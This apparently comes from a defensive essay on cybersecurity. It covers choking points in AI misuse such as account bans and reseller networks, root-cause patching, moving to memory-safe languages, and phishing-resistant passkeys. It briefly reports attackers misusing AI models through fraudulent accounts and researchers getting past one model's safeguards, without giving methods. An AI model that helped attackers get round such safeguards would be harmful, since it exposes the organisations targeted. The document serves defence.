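The approach of *Click Trajectories* can also help identify bottlenecks in AI misuse. A resource is a good target if few suppliers offer it and attackers can't replace it before defenders cut it off again. Only a few companies offer the most capable models, so these models resemble the banks. Accounts for using them are more like domain names, because an attacker who loses one can open another.

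Closing accounts interrupts attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them and warning the victims, but the report couldn't show whether the group continued its attacks with another model.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with either "cheap, capable open models" or access from illegal resellers. Account bans don't affect attackers who run an open model privately. The agency doesn't say how many attacks used each type of model access, so we can't tell how many better account controls might have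 stopped.

Resellers are an easier target because their customers still depend on the AI company, but a reseller can be very large. In February 2026 Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. That network served companies trying to copy Claude's abilities, but the same arrangement could hide hackers.

An AI company could make test purchases, as the brand owners did. It could buy access from a reseller, send a recognisable request, and see which account it came from. Researchers tried something similar with fake Twitter accounts. They spent about $5,000 on 120,000 accounts from 27 sellers, then used patterns in how the sellers had registered them to find millions more. Just after Twitter suspended these accounts, 90% of newly bought ones were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later this had fallen to 50%, so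 the sellers were adapting quickly. The method did little harm to legitimate users, since only about 58 per million flagged accounts were genuine.

AI companies can also verify customers' identities before giving them access to their models' most dangerous abilities. This costs the company some sales and makes every legitimate customer prove who they are. The benefit depends on how much better the restricted model is than the alternatives. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, much weaker models could write the same demonstration, so verification would have prevented little. It could prevent much more if only one company's model could find a particular kind of flaw, but that benefit would last only until an open model caught up.

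Attackers can replace the hacking frameworks too. The NCSC names Artex as the one receiving most attention and lists five others. Like Google, the agency finds the frameworks easy to detect for now. More importantly for defenders, it finds that the attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness and that established security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Against ordinary intrusions, defenders therefore seem to gain more from fixing the weaknesses than from targeting the AI, because the weaknesses are the same whether the attacker uses a restricted model, an open one or no AI at all.

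### Repairing the cause of a flaw

Software makers often patch only part of a weakness. Google's Maddie Stone examined the 41 zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers were found using in 2022 and concluded that 17 were variants of vulnerabilities already reported. "Variant" here means a related flaw, or the same flaw reached another way, not just a rewritten attack. In some cases, the earlier patch had blocked the path used in a demonstration but left the cause in place. In others, a later change had brought back a flaw that had been fixed. Apple fixed one flaw in its browser engine in 2013, but the flaw returned in 2016, and attackers were using it by 2022.

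The 17 cases are a minimum, because researchers may not have recognised every connection. They also cover only zero-days that someone caught attackers using, so the share among all vulnerabilities could be quite different.

Suppose a program copies whatever a user types into a space that holds 100 characters, and someone reports that a longer username makes it crash. If the developer only limits the length of usernames, the repair is incomplete, because an attacker can enter a long postal address, which the same routine copies. A *root-cause repair* would make the copying routine check the length, which protects every field that uses it. The developer would then look for other routines with the same mistake and add a test that fails if anyone removes the check.

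Suppose a narrow patch takes the maker four hours and the fuller repair takes 40. Narrow patches save the maker time unless it expects to need more than ten. But if 1,000 customers each spend two hours testing and installing a patch, every additional patch takes them 2,000 hours in total. Avoiding just one would save them far more time than the 36 extra hours the fuller repair takes. The maker does the extra work and its customers receive most of the benefit, which helps explain why makers may choose the narrow patch.

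Attackers can use AI as curl's bug reporters do, to check new fixes for omissions, so an incomplete patch protects customers for less time than it used to. AI can also help developers search for similar mistakes before they release a patch. However, a change to a shared routine can break more software than a change to one field, so it needs more testing. In an emergency, the maker can release the narrow patch first, provided it later replaces that patch with a more complete one.

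### Removing memory-safety flaws

The length mistake in this example is a *memory-safety flaw*, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, such as memory past the end of a list or memory it has already released. A lot of older system software is written in C and C++, which leave it to programmers to prevent these flaws. Rust, Kotlin and Java prevent most of them or stop the program when one occurs.

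In 2019, 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android operating system were memory-safety flaws. Google then began writing more of its new code in safer languages. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%, and in 2025 it fell below 20%. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall merely because other flaws became more numerous.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. It explains that most flaws are in recently written code, because developers find and fix them as code ages. In the projects it examined, five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. At those rates, Android's 223 flaws would have fallen to between 30 and 66 after five years. The actual result is in that range, which supports the explanation, although better testing and other protections probably contributed.

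In 2025 Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The ratio is very uncertain because the Rust figure comes from a single flaw in about five million lines, which Google caught before release. Rust code is also newer, so researchers have had less time to search it, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

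The maker pays for training, new tools and connecting new code to old. Google recovers some of that expense because its Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than similar C++ changes, and larger ones needed reversing about a quarter as often. A small company with one experienced C programmer may not see the same savings. Customers need only install their normal updates to benefit, but they may wait years.

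AI-assisted discovery weakens the case for leaving old code alone. Old code may contain few flaws per line, but a model can search all of it, as Mythos Preview did when it found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports the NCSC head's warning that flaws people tolerated for far too long can now be discovered and exploited on an enormous scale. Makers may therefore have to replace old code that handles data from strangers sooner than Google's figures suggest. AI could make the rewriting cheaper, though someone still has to check that the new program behaves like the old one.

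Attackers can target code still written in C, such as the drivers that operate a phone's graphics chip. They can also look for flaws that memory safety doesn't prevent. For example, a banking program written in Rust can still let one customer read another's statement if its developer forgot to check who was requesting it.

### Logins that resist phishing

An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw. Phishing messages trick people into typing their passwords into a fake website, and AI can write a different one for each recipient. Codes sent by text message help only partly, because the fake site can ask for the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds.

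Passkeys and hardware security keys remove the reusable secret that all these messages are trying to obtain:

1. When a user registers with a website, the device creates a pair of linked numbers. It keeps one secret and gives the other to the site.
2. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, which the device signs with the secret number.
3. The browser includes the site's true address in what the device signs, and the device uses a key only for the site where the user registered it.

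A fake site with a slightly different address can't get a signature that the real site will accept, even if the user believes the message. The protection doesn't depend on the message's wording, so the attacker gains nothing by writing another thousand versions.

Google published a comparison of additional login checks in 2019, with researchers from two American universities. These are the shares of account takeover attempts that each check blocked:

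| Check | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The users with security keys had chosen them and may have been more careful than most. In 2022, however, keys also protected people who were fooled. Attackers texted links to fake login pages to employees of more than 100 companies. Three employees at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't get in because every login required a hardware security key. The same campaign succeeded against the communications company Twilio.

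Hardware keys cost roughly $30 each, and every employee needs a spare. A company with 1,000 employees would pay about $60,000, plus the cost of helping people who lose their keys. Passkeys stored on phones and computers avoid most of the hardware cost. A company can start using either within weeks if its systems support them, but replacing old programs that accept only passwords can take years. Employees also no longer have to judge every login page correctly.

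Attackers then look for ways around the login. If a site still accepts a password and a text-message code as a backup, they can steal those instead. They can also infect a computer and copy the session cookie, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in, or persuade a help desk to register a new device. The chairman of Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, said a 2025 break-in at the company had begun with impersonation and involved an outside supplier. The company expected to lose about £300 million in profit. A defender who introduces passkeys therefore also has to make account recovery stricter, and some legitimate users who lose their devices will wait longer to get back in.
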